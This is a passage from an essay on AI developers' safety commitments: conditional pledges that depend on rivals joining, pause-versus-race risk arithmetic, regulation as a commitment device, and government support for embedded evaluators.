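Some developers hesitate to make a burdensome promise because they would be the only ones bound by it. They can instead make one that takes effect only once named rivals have made it too. Such a promise requires nothing of the developer until then, so it is weak evidence of whether the developer is careful. It may also never take effect if its conditions are too demanding.

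A promise that takes effect only if every named rival joins may never take effect. The treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some of them still hadn't three decades after it opened for signature in 1996. If a developer names five rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 33%, but the chance that at least four join is 74%. A developer that wants its promise to take effect should therefore allow for one holdout, unless that company alone could ruin the arrangement.

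Waiting for rivals is also an answer to the objection that strict promises help the least careful company. If a careful developer binds itself to pause and its customers move to a careless one, the world may end up less safe. Whether it does depends on which model is more dangerous. Suppose the careful developer's new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the rival's has a 5% chance, and a pause would lead everyone to use the rival's model. Pausing would then raise the risk by 3 percentage points. If the careful developer's model had an 8% chance instead, pausing would lower the risk by 3 points, even though the rival would gain customers. A pledge to pause usually applies in cases more like the second, when the developer has found its own model unusually dangerous, though rivals may soon have equally dangerous ones.

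The objection is much weaker against the other devices. Letting evaluators in or asking a trust to approve amendments hardly slows a developer down, so the race is a poor excuse for refusing to do either.

### Asking to be regulated

A developer that finds it hard to bind itself may want the government to do it. "The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation" (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models a company that builds a general AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, safety standards for both companies can leave each better off than no regulation, because the standards work as a commitment device.

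As a simplified example, suppose two companies can each spend 3 on making a product safer, and each investment raises their joint sales by 4, which they split equally. Investing brings a company 2 and costs it 3, so neither invests. If the law makes both invest, each receives 4 and pays 3, so each gains 1. Both therefore have reason to lobby for the law. Laufer and his co-authors also found that a weak standard for only the adapting company can make the product less safe than no standard.

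A law also avoids several weaknesses of private devices. The developer cannot repeal it alone, and it can cover rivals and give evaluators an employer that the developer cannot dismiss. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from building its own successors without people. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward this framework.

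A company can ask for a law to avoid a stricter one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that was stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A developer's support for regulation is therefore good evidence that it cares about safety only if the law would burden that developer and leave stronger rules in place.

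Mercer reports that Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. The most revealing part will be whether Anthropic asks governments to take away its own power to choose and dismiss the evaluators.
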